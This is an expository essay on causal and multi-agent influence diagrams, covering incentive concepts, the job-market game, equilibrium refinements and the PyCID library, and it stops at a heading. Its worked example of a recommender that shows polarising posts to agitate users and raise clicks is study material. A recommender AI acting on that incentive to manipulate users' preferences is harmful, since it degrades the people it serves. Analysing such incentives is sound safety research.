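# Multi-agent influence diagrams and an AI system's incentives toward several stakeholders

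## Influence diagrams and incentives with one decision-maker

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what a decision-maker can choose, what it wants and the circumstances in between, and its arrows show which of these depend on which others. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. AI safety researchers have since used them to work out which parts of the world a system has reason to influence, given what it can observe, do and gain.

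An AI system's incentives to influence the world are a more pressing concern when they involve influencing people. A recommender system or a negotiating assistant acts on behalf of some people while interacting with others, and its objective can give it a reason to change what they believe or want. Multi-agent influence diagrams are the natural tool for modeling such cases because they represent the decisions and utilities of several parties. They build on concepts for a single decision-maker, where the theory is best established.

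Researchers still use single-agent diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw a diagram of their task before they act and revise it as they work.

### Nodes, arrows and a small recommender

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph (no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point) with three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, represent choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds or octagons, represent the quantities whose expected sum the decision-maker tries to maximise. All other variables are chance nodes. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information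 link, meaning the decision-maker knows the variable's value when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) requires every arrow to be causal, whereas much of the older literature required this only downstream of a decision.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the example of a system that picks posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The diagram has nodes for the choice of posts (D), the user's preferences after seeing them (X) and the clicks (U). The posts affect the preferences, and the two together determine the clicks, so the arrows are D → X, X → U and D → U. Two more nodes, the user's original preferences and a viewing history, help with questions about information. The original preferences affect both X and the viewing history, and an information link runs from the history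 to D.

The graph specifies only which variables depend on which. A model adds the possible values of each variable and a probability table for each variable that is not a decision. A policy gives the probability of each choice for each possible observation, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and d-separation

Seeing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. Setting X to x, written do(X = x), means replacing the mechanism that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In Carey's example, a sprinkler works half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler works and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who sees healthy grass should be 90% sure that the sprinkler is working, but someone who transplants healthy grass onto the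 lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler and should stay at 50%.

X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. In the recommender, this is the preferences the user would have had after seeing posts d. A nested counterfactual puts one such hypothetical inside another. For example, U_{X_d} is the number of clicks if the user saw the posts the system actually chose but had the preferences that posts d would have produced, so switching to d affects U_{X_d} only through preferences.

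Computing this requires a model in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own random input, so that the same user, with the same random inputs, appears in both the real and the hypothetical case. No experiment can show one user in both cases at once, so estimating U_{X_d} from data always requires further assumptions.

The last tool, d-separation, is a rule for telling from the graph alone whether one variable can provide information about another, given the variables already known. Information passes along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) until someone observes the middle node B. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks information until someone observes B or one of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, the known variables d-separate them. In a standard example that Everitt and colleagues repeat, a burglar or a small earthquake can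 set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. News of an earthquake is no evidence about burglars until the call comes, after which it makes a burglar less likely.

### Information the decision-maker needs

The value of information of a variable is how much the decision-maker's best expected utility increases if they can observe the variable before deciding. For a player who wins one point by correctly guessing a fair coin flip, seeing the coin first is worth half a point. The graphical test applies to any variable the decision does not affect. Observing such a variable can be worth something only if some path still links it to a utility node downstream of the decision after conditioning on the decision and everything else the decision-maker observes.

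Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a system that recommends calorie intake using data from a fitness tracker. The step count is useful because it is evidence of physical activity, which the system cannot measure. An estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count adds nothing, since the step count d-separates it from fitness. Others had already shown that observing a variable that fails the test never helps. The 2019 paper showed the converse, that if a variable passes the test in a single-decision graph, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes observing it useful.

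A decision-maker has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the decision. The decision-maker need not observe the variable. A diagram allows a response incentive if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after deleting every information link that carries nothing useful. In the recommender, such a path runs from original preferences through viewing history to posts, so the system can have reason to tailor its posts to tastes it never observes directly.

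Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Carey wants a shutdown command to influence a system's decisions in this way. In another of his examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, school affects the grade, and gender, by assumption, affects neither. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race, which is not an input to the predictor, but not on gender, which is. Carey also proves that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that a change to the attribute would change some decisions.

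### The control incentive

An older concept, the value of control, is how much a decision-maker would gain if it could set a variable at will. This is too broad a guide to behaviour because it includes variables the decision-maker may be unable to influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately but may have no way to make that happen. The paper proposed the control incentive, now usually called the instrumental control incentive, to cover only what a decision-maker has both the means and a reason to influence.

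Let pa_D be what the decision-maker observes. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some observation pa_D that occurs with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the optimal policy obtains. The left-hand side is the utility it would obtain if its action had all its usual effects, except that X turned out as though the action had been d. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates this with two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that acts through every other route. If changing the first copy alone changes the utility, there is a control incentive on X. A later restatement in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024)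 averages over observations instead of conditioning on them. This test is slightly more demanding, because a gain after one observation can cancel a loss after another.

Suppose that polarising posts always leave the user agitated and neutral posts always leave the user calm. The table gives illustrative numbers of clicks for each combination of post and mood, including the two that arise only in hypotheticals, under two models of the user.

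| Posts | User's preferences | Clicks, model A | Clicks, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | Agitated | 14 | 14 |
| Polarising | Calm (hypothetical) | 8 | 14 |
| Neutral | Calm | 10 | 10 |
| Neutral | Agitated (hypothetical) | 6 | 10 |

In model A the best policy is to show polarising posts, for 14 clicks. Keep those posts but give the user the preferences that neutral posts would have produced, and the clicks fall to 8. Since 8 is not 14, there is a control incentive on the user's preferences. (Simply switching to neutral posts would yield 10, but that comparison mixes the effect through preferences with the direct effect of the posts.)

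A control incentive does not by itself predict manipulation, because the inequality does not specify the direction of the influence. If agitated users clicked less, the system's best policy might be to keep the user calm, and it would still have a control incentive on the user's preferences under the formula. Similarly, Carey notes that penalizing a system for moving a user's opinions away from a baseline gives it a new reason to control those opinions, by holding them in place.

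Under the graphical criterion, a single-decision graph admits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect the utility by way of X, so the two sides of the formula are equal. To prove the other direction, Carey takes a graph that has the path and builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each variable along the path copies the one before it. The only optimal choice is 1, which earns a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility to 0. This proof is a version for sets of variables of one in a 2021 conference paper by Everitt, Carey and others, which brought the single-agent criteria together.

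A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, but other models with the same graph may not. Model B has the same arrows as model A, but its clicks don't vary with preferences, so it has no control incentive on preferences. Ties can also remove the incentive. If neutral posts also earned 14 clicks whatever the user's mood, one optimal policy would not depend on preferences at all, and the definition covers only what holds for every optimal policy. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, and the numbers are needed to tell whether a particular model has it. The graph also doesn't show the size of a path's effect, which could be six clicks or a thousandth of a click.

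### Side effects

The system in model B still does harm. It shows polarising posts because they earn 14 clicks instead of 10, and the user ends up agitated. The agitation is a side effect, since the system would do equally well without it. Carey covers such cases with a broader notion, the impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable by more than some threshold from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. A graph admits an impact incentive on X whenever X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path from the decision to the utility node runs through X. Carey's real-world example is similar to model B, in that a user may prefer to click on persuasive videos even before the videos have changed anyone's mind.

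Removing a control incentive does not by itself protect the person. An objective can remove the incentive by giving the system no credit for clicks it gains by changing the person's preferences. But, as *Counterfactual control incentives* stresses, the arrow from posts to preferences stays in the diagram, and the system may still shift the person's opinions without aiming to.

Whether an effect counts as an aim or a side effect also depends on which part of the system the diagram treats as the decision-maker. Carey considers a program that learns a score for each action, equal to the reward it expects to follow, and then picks the action with the highest score. If the diagram treats the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, the future state lies on the path from action to reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on it. If it treats only the part that maximises the score as the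 agent, that part's effect on the future state becomes a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams, and any harm it does to the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. This seems to be a weakness of the concept, because the absence of a control incentive is reassuring only if the diagram represents the system correctly.

### Where a stakeholder sits

A stakeholder, any party whose interests the outcome affects, can have any of three roles in a diagram. They may own a decision, as a user does when choosing what to click. They may own a utility that the system is supposed to serve, such as the user's satisfaction with an evening's viewing, which makes them one of the system's principals. Or they may be a bystander whose state the system merely affects, such as the user's sister, who has to live with the agitation. One person can have more than one role.

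The recommender diagram does not model the user as an agent. It represents the user's preferences as a chance node and clicks as the system's utility, so it omits both the user's choice to click and what the user wants from the service. Adding the user's satisfaction as a utility node only partly fixes this. With one decision-maker, the diagram adds all utilities together, so the system would trade satisfaction against clicks at a rate set by the values assigned to each.

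The single-agent definitions are less suited to stakeholders who make their own decisions. They allow only one decision node, so the modeller has to specify everyone else's behaviour in advance. As Carey and colleagues note, a decision with a fixed policy becomes an ordinary variable. The user's clicking, for example, becomes a table of probabilities for each combination of posts and preferences. The other party can then react to what the system does, but never changes its rule for reacting.

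That can be a fair description of habit. It is a poor one of anybody who adapts, because most of these incentives rest on a comparison with a hypothetical world, and people might behave differently there. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious on learning that the decision-maker has better information. With several agents, extra information can even lower expected utility, which cannot happen to a lone optimiser. (They exempt response incentives, whose definition already holds the policy fixed while the world changes.)

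Their other example is a learning system with two parts, an actor that picks actions the critic will score highly and a critic that learns to predict reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs to it from the action through the state of the world. The actor still comes to behave as if it were steering the world towards reward, because the critic has adapted its scores. The single-decision criterion does not capture this behaviour, so Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on it only where no other mechanism adapts to the change in question. That condition fails if a user notices the feed getting angrier and starts to skip it, rather than clicking out of habit.

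## Diagrams with several decision-makers

A user who starts skipping an angrier feed is choosing in response to the system's behavior. To represent that choice, a diagram has to include the user's own decision and objective. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced a diagram that does this for any number of parties in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They wanted to represent large games compactly and solve them faster, and the causal interpretation came later.

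### Agents, rules and outcomes

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the same kinds of nodes as a single-agent diagram: chance, decision and utility. It adds a set of agents, and each decision or utility node belongs to one of them. An arrow from a variable into a decision node still means that the node's owner knows the variable's value when choosing, so different agents can know different things.

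A decision rule gives the probability of each choice for each observation, and a policy profile is one rule for every decision in the game. A decision rule has the same form as the probability table of a chance node. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram is therefore an ordinary probabilistic model, and the probability of a complete outcome v under the profile π is a product:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(v) \;=\; \prod_{V \notin \mathbf{D}} \Pr(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

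The first product covers the chance and utility nodes, whose probability tables are part of the game's definition, and the second covers the decision nodes, whose rules the agents choose. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes. In the recommender example, clicks can now belong to the system and satisfaction to the user, so the modeller no longer has to decide how to weight one against the other.

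### A job market

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small hiring game as its running example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has access to the worker's education but not their temperament, and hires or rejects them.

The diagram has five nodes: temperament (T), the worker's education decision (E), the firm's hiring decision (H), the worker's utility (U_W) and the firm's utility (U_F). The worker knows their own temperament, so there is an arrow T → E. The firm sees only education, so there is an arrow E → H but none from T to H. The worker's utility depends on T, E and H, and the firm's depends on T and H.

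| Worker | Firm | Worker's payoff, no university | Worker's payoff, university | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Hires | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Rejects | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lazy | Hires | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Rejects | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, that hard-working workers go to university and lazy ones don't, and that the firm hires graduates and nobody else. The worker's expected utility is then 2 (an even chance of 4 or 0) and the firm's is 1.5. But a lazy worker could get 3 instead of 0 by going to university. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so this profile is not one, though the game has several.

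### Strategic relevance

The firm needs to know the worker's decision rule for going to university, even though it sees whether the worker went. Let q be the probability that an applicant with a given education is hard-working. Hiring gives the firm 3q − 2(1 − q) on average and rejecting gives it −q, so hiring is better whenever q is above 1/3. The firm should therefore hire a graduate if only hard-working people go to university (q = 1) and reject a graduate if only lazy people go (q = 0).

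Koller and Milch call decision D′ strategically relevant to decision D if changing the decision rule at D′, with everything else fixed, can make an optimal rule at D stop being optimal. To test for this graphically, they add a new parent to D′ that represents its decision rule. They then check whether, given D and everything its owner observes when making it, information can pass from the new parent to a utility node that belongs to D's owner and is downstream of D.

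The worker's decision rule, Π_E, is relevant to the firm because the path Π_E → E ← T → U_F is open. Education is a collider on this path, and the firm observes it, which opens the path, just as the security company's call connected burglars with earthquakes. The firm's rule, Π_H, is also relevant to the worker, because the worker can't see the hiring decision in advance and the path Π_H → H → U_W is therefore open. If the firm could also see temperament, the first path would be blocked at T. The firm would hire hard-working applicants and reject lazy ones, whatever rule they had used to decide whether to go to university.

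The test has the same kind of guarantee as the single-agent criteria. Koller and Milch proved that a decision that fails the test is never relevant, and that a decision that passes it is relevant in at least one game with the same graph.

Relevance also determines the order in which one can solve a game. In another example, Alice considers poisoning a tree that blocks her view. Her neighbour Bob, who owns the tree, sees whether it is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor came and then decides whether to build a patio. Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, because he needs to know only the tree's condition. One can therefore work out his rule first, then Alice's rule for the patio and finally her rule for the poison. In the job market example, each rule relies on the other, so one has to solve for both together.

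### Mechanised graphs

The ordinary diagram of the job market has an arrow from education to hiring and none back, since hiring comes later. But a worker who expects the firm to hire only graduates has reason to choose differently from one who expects it to hire everybody. The worker's decision rule therefore depends on the firm's, and the ordinary arrows don't show this.

Hammond and colleagues give every node an extra parent that represents its mechanism. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule, written Π, and any other node's mechanism is its probability table, written Θ. Arrows between these new nodes show what each decision rule depends on. In the job market example, arrows run in both directions between Π_E and Π_H. The resulting cycle means only that the two rules have to be compatible, not that the diagram contradicts itself. Ordinary causal models usually assume that mechanisms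 are independent of one another, which does not hold in games.

No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who already knows the firm's rule doesn't also need to know its payoffs. The payoffs still affect the worker's choice indirectly, along Θ_{U_F} → Π_H → Π_E → E. If hiring a lazy worker cost the firm 20 instead of 2, the firm would hire only applicants with more than a 5/6 chance of being hard-working, and a worker who had expected a job without a degree would have to reconsider whether to get one. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this effect, because no arrow leaves U_F.

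The arrows in the mechanised graph depend on how the agents choose. Hammond and colleagues represent this with a rationality relation for each decision, which lists the acceptable decision rules given everything else. There may be several, since an agent can be indifferent between them. The relation might require a best response, or only a rule within a small margin of the best. A policy profile that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome. If every relation requires a best response and each agent has one decision rule, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

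Changing the standard for a rational decision can change the graph. If the worker's rule only has to be a best response, it depends on the share of hard-working people in the population, because when nobody is lazy, a best response can include any plan for what a lazy worker would do. A stricter standard that requires a sensible choice in every situation removes the arrow from that share to the worker's rule.

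The framework also assumes that every agent knows all the probability tables. This seems a strong assumption for people dealing with an AI system, since few users of a recommender know what it optimises. Hammond and colleagues say that one can relax this assumption, but they do not address the complications.

### Causal games and two kinds of intervention

In a plain MAID, the arrows between variables that nobody chooses may reflect only statistical dependence, which is enough for finding equilibria but not for predicting the effects of an intervention. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal, so do(X = x) has its usual meaning under any policy profile. If the game has several rational outcomes, a question about an intervention has a set of answers, one for each outcome.

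With several agents, it also matters whether they know about an intervention when they choose their policies. They can adapt to a pre-policy intervention, which happens before they choose, but not to a post-policy intervention, which happens afterwards. On the mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node and leaves the decision rules as they were. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and its effects can spread to other agents' decision rules.

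As a post-policy question, Hammond and colleagues ask how a worker would fare if somebody forced them to go to university without the firm's knowledge. Half of all workers are hard-working, so going to university lowers a worker's utility by 1.5 on average. The worker's expected utility is therefore 5r − 1.5, where r is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. The paper gives the answers −1.5 and 3.5, which are the two ends of a range. In some equilibria nobody goes to university, so the firm's policy towards graduates doesn't affect its payoff, and r can be anything from 0 to 1.

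In the pre-policy question, a coin flip decides who goes to university, and the firm knows this before it sets its hiring rule. A degree is then no evidence of temperament, so every applicant has a 1/2 chance of being hard-working. That is above the 1/3 threshold for hiring, so the firm hires everybody, and the only answer this time is an expected utility of 4.25 for the worker.

Part of the difference arises because the lottery sends only half the workers to university. In a fairer comparison, university is still compulsory, but the firm knows this in advance. The firm then hires graduates, since half of them are hard-working, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

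The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes concerns what agents know, rather than the order of moves in the game. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain it through repeated play in *Discovering Agents*. A change that applies in every round is pre-policy, because a learner has time to adapt to it, while a change to one round after learning has settled is post-policy. For a recommender's users, a permanent redesign of the feed would be a pre-policy change, and one evening of unusual recommendations would be a post-policy one.

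The recent review for practitioners by Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, works through only a post-policy case. In one equilibrium of their example, a state issues an explicit warning only when it is strong, and its adversary attacks only when it is weak. The state's expected utility is 1 given that it issues an explicit warning, but 0 if its allies force it to issue one whatever its strength. Vonk and colleagues leave out pre-policy interventions on the grounds that these have no further implications for practical implementation. That may be right about the information a modeller has to collect, but the job market example shows that pre-policy and post-policy interventions can give quite different answers. Vonk and colleagues also note that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited.

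Counterfactual questions, including the one behind the control incentive, need the same kind of deterministic model as with one agent, here called a structural causal game. These questions are harder to answer when agents randomise. Suppose a firm hires four in five applicants without a degree, and one of them gets the job. The hiring probabilities don't determine whether the same random draw would have got that applicant hired under a different rule. Hammond and colleagues treat the random draws as independent across rules and across observations, and acknowledge that other choices can lead to different answers.

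### Comparison with game trees

Game theorists usually draw a sequential game as a tree with a branch for every possible history. The tree for the job market branches on temperament, then education, then hiring, so it has eight endpoints, and the firm decides at four points. Because the firm can't see temperament, the tree groups these four points into two information sets, one for graduates and one for everyone else, and the firm has to follow the same rule throughout each set. The MAID shows this restriction by leaving out the arrow from T to H.

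A diagram can be far smaller than the equivalent game tree. Koller and Milch consider landowners along a new road, each deciding what to build. Each cares about the neighbouring plots, has private information about their own land and sees only what stands immediately to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of plots, whereas the tree grows exponentially. With three possible values for each variable, the tree for four plots has 6,561 endpoints. By using strategic relevance to split the game into small pieces, Koller and Milch solved a version with 34 plots, whose tree would have had 3^68 endpoints, in about an hour and 21 minutes.

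Trees work better when the available options depend heavily on earlier moves, because a straightforward MAID then has to include combinations that never arise and can be exponentially larger than the tree. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) therefore claims only that MAIDs are more compact for many games.

One can convert a MAID into a game tree that gives every agent the same payoffs under matching policies, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. The MAID seems more convenient for studying incentives because it represents a user's mood as a single node, and one can check whether a path runs through it. In a tree, the same mood may appear in many branches.

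### Deciding what counts as a decision

All of this assumes that the modeller already knows which nodes are decisions and what each decision-maker wants. Carey's program that learns a score for each action showed how much can depend on that. Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test, based on the idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

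The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left. Its decision rule also depends on how slippery the ice is, because a mouse that usually slid the wrong way would do better to aim away from the cheese.

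The experimenter cuts connections to distinguish what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position is only a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, which marks getting the cheese as a utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether, which marks the choice as a decision.

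Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind recovers the correct diagram under demanding assumptions. The agents must respond optimally in every situation, know about each change and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its parents. These conditions are realistic for a small simulation, but for people the procedure is mostly a thought experiment, useful when two modellers disagree about a diagram.

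The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An installed thermostat doesn't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when its design process is included. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. This reasoning fits language-model agents less well, because they can read about a change in their situation and revise their plans without further training.

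The test exposes a problem with reading incentives from an ordinary diagram. In one proposed design, a recommender's utility depends on the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, not on actual clicks. No path runs from the recommender's posts through the user's changed opinions to its utility, so the single-agent criterion finds no control incentive on those opinions. But if the model learned from past data about users whom the posts had already influenced, a change in how people react to posts would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis can be trusted only when decision rules are the only mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms.

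Kenton and colleagues find a similar problem with the actor and critic, both of which the test identifies as agents. A modeller who draws only the critic as an agent finds no control incentive on the state of the world, but a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward does show one. The researchers say that analysing the detailed version would require a concept of incentives for several agents that covers the joint influence of the actor and critic.

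### What the software computes

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for working with these diagrams. For one agent, the library finds optimal policies, computes expected utilities and calculates the effects of interventions. In graphs with a single decision, it also lists the nodes that can have value of information, value of control, a response incentive or a control incentive. It applies the graphical criteria, so it shares their limits.

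For several agents, the library draws a graph of which decisions rely on which others and lists the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the job market example, that list would leave out an equilibrium in which hard-working people go to university half the time. The library can also find subgame perfect equilibria, which exclude threats that a rational agent would never carry out. It can classify some of an agent's reasons to care about a decision, but it does not compute incentives for several agents. Fox and colleagues list this as a likely extension.

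## Equilibrium concepts and the behaviour they predict

In a game, each agent's expected utility depends on every agent's policy, so fully describing one agent's incentives requires specifying how the others behave. In the job market example, a worker's reason to get a degree depends on the firm's hiring rule, which the diagram does not specify.

A multi-agent influence diagram does not specify what the agents will do. An equilibrium concept adds an assumption about what they do when all of them are responding to one another, and different concepts can predict different behaviour in the same game.

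### Nash equilibria of the job market

To state the Nash condition formally, let EU_i(π) be the expected sum of agent i's utility nodes under the profile π. Write π^i for agent i's policy and π^{-i} for everybody else's. The profile is a Nash equilibrium of a MAID if, for every agent i and every policy ρ that i could adopt instead,

$$\mathrm{EU}_i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \;\geq\; \mathrm{EU}_i(\rho, \pi^{-i}).$$

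When an agent considers changing its policy, it treats the other agents' policies as fixed, but their actions can still vary with what they observe. For example, a worker considering skipping university takes the firm's hiring rule as given, and that rule may treat non-graduates differently.

When half of all workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium. The table adds the firm's expected utility.

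| Who goes to university | Chance of hiring a graduate | Chance of hiring a non-graduate | Worker's expected utility | Firm's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half of the hard-working | 1 | 4/5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Everybody | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Hiring is a best response for the firm whenever it assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to the applicant being hard-working. If nobody goes to university, the firm learns nothing from the lack of a degree, so this probability stays at 1/2. The firm then gets 0.5 on average from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting. Workers get 5 without a degree, and with one they could get at most 4 if hard-working or 3 if lazy, so they have no reason to change either.

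If everybody goes to university, graduates are also hard-working with probability 1/2, and the firm hires them. If the firm would reject anyone without a degree, a hard-working worker gets 4 by going and a lazy one gets 3, while either would get 0 by staying away. The firm loses nothing by this rule because it never meets a non-graduate. It could also hire non-graduates with probability up to 3/5, since a lazy worker would then get at most 3 by staying away.

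In the remaining equilibrium, a third of non-graduates are hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent about hiring them. It hires four in five of them, so a hard-working worker gets a payoff of 4 with or without a degree, and a lazy worker does better without one.

The firm does equally well in all three equilibria, while the worker's expected utility ranges from 3.5 to 5. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium a real labour market would reach.

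### Empty threats and small mistakes

Game theorists often try to narrow down a game's equilibria with refinements, which are extra conditions that the agents' policies must meet. In 2021 Hammond and colleagues extended two refinements to MAIDs, one that rules out empty threats and one that requires policies to withstand small mistakes.

An example with two warehouse robots shows what each removes. Robot one fills orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something a third of the time. Robot two sees which speed robot one chose and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakage but has an even chance of obstructing robot one. Robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one and loses 3 for a breakage. Robot two earns 6 if everything ends up in good repair and pays 1 to patrol. These are the expected payoffs:

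| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one's payoff | Robot two's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | Doesn't patrol | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Doesn't patrol | 2 | 6 |

(The 2 in the first row follows the calculations of Hammond and colleagues, which seem to assume that robot one pays no breakage penalty when obstructed.)

In one Nash equilibrium, robot two always patrols and robot one moves quickly. Robot one would get 1 instead of 2 by slowing down, and robot two would get 4 instead of 5 by staying put. But robot two's policy is to patrol even after a slow move, when patrolling would earn it 5 and staying put would earn it 6. This is an empty threat, and it doesn't reduce robot two's payoff in this equilibrium because robot one never moves slowly.

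A subgame perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that the agents could reach under some policies. A subgame is a part of the game that one can solve separately. In a MAID, a subgame must include every node whose decision rule or probability table is relevant to a decision inside it, and every node on a directed path between two of its members. Fixing the values of the nodes outside this set gives a particular subgame. Robot two's choice after a slow move is one such subgame, so in a subgame perfect equilibrium robot two does not patrol after that move.

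Robot two must therefore patrol after a quick move and stay put after a slow one. Robot one gets 2 either way, so there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which it moves slowly and another in which it moves quickly.

Trembling-hand perfection breaks this tie. In a perturbed game, every agent has to take every available action with at least some small probability. A profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of Nash equilibria in some sequence of perturbed games as those minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Suppose robot two makes the wrong choice with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one. Robot one then expects

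$$2(1-\varepsilon) + 4\varepsilon = 2 + 2\varepsilon \quad\text{from moving quickly,}\qquad 2(1-\varepsilon') + \varepsilon' = 2 - \varepsilon' \quad\text{from moving slowly.}$$

Moving quickly is better however small the mistakes are, so the equilibrium with the slow robot disappears. In two-agent games, this refinement removes every weakly dominated policy, meaning any policy for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Moving slowly is weakly dominated here because it earns robot one at most 2, while moving quickly always earns at least 2.

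In both the equilibrium that survives and the one with the empty threat, robot one hurries and robot two patrols. They differ only in what robot two would do if robot one slowed down, so an engineer who secretly forced robot one to go slowly would see robot two patrol in only one of them. This difference matters for incentives too, because the control incentive also depends on what would have followed a different action.

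### Why a MAID can have more subgames than a tree

In a game tree, a subgame is a branch that contains everything after its starting point and doesn't split an information set. A MAID can have subgames that the corresponding game tree lacks. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, describes a variant of the job market in which the firm cares whether a worker went to university but not whether they are hard-working. The firm still can't see temperament, so its information sets still stretch across the branches for hard-working and lazy workers, and the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. The MAID no longer has an arrow from temperament to the firm's utility, so the firm's decision doesn't depend on the worker's decision rule, and one can solve it separately for graduates and non-graduates.

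Suppose, for illustration, that the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, 1 from hiring a non-graduate and 0 from rejecting anybody. If it threatens to reject all non-graduates, everybody goes to university, and this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame perfect in the tree, because the tree has no smaller subgame in which to test the threat. The MAID has such a subgame, and in it the firm would give up a gain of 1 by rejecting a non-graduate. Subgame perfection in the MAID therefore requires the firm to hire everybody, so nobody goes to university.

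Fox finds that using the extra subgames also speeds up finding a Nash equilibrium, in the best case making it exponentially faster than in the tree.

### The refinements applied to the job market

Neither refinement removes any equilibrium of the original job market. The worker's rule and the firm's rule are relevant to each other, so no smaller subgame contains either decision, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

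Hammond and colleagues do not test trembling-hand perfection on this game, but one can check it from the definition. The equilibrium in which everybody goes to university passes, though it looks the most vulnerable because it can rest on the firm's rejecting non-graduates it never meets. The definition requires only that some sequence of perturbed games support the equilibrium, so we can choose one in which lazy workers skip university by mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones. Fewer than a third of non-graduates are then hard-working, and the firm is right to reject them. If lazy workers make the mistake exactly twice as often, the firm is indifferent, which supports the versions of this equilibrium in which it would hire some non-graduates.

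The same reasoning applies to every hiring rule for graduates in the equilibrium where nobody goes. The mixed equilibrium survives because the firm already meets applicants of both kinds, so small mistakes shift its probabilities only slightly.

The result would change if both kinds of worker had to make mistakes equally often. Half of the accidental non-graduates would then be hard-working, so the firm would hire them and workers would stop going to university. Whether the equilibrium in which everyone attends is believable therefore depends on which kind of worker is more likely to make mistakes, which the diagram doesn't show.

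### Memory and existence

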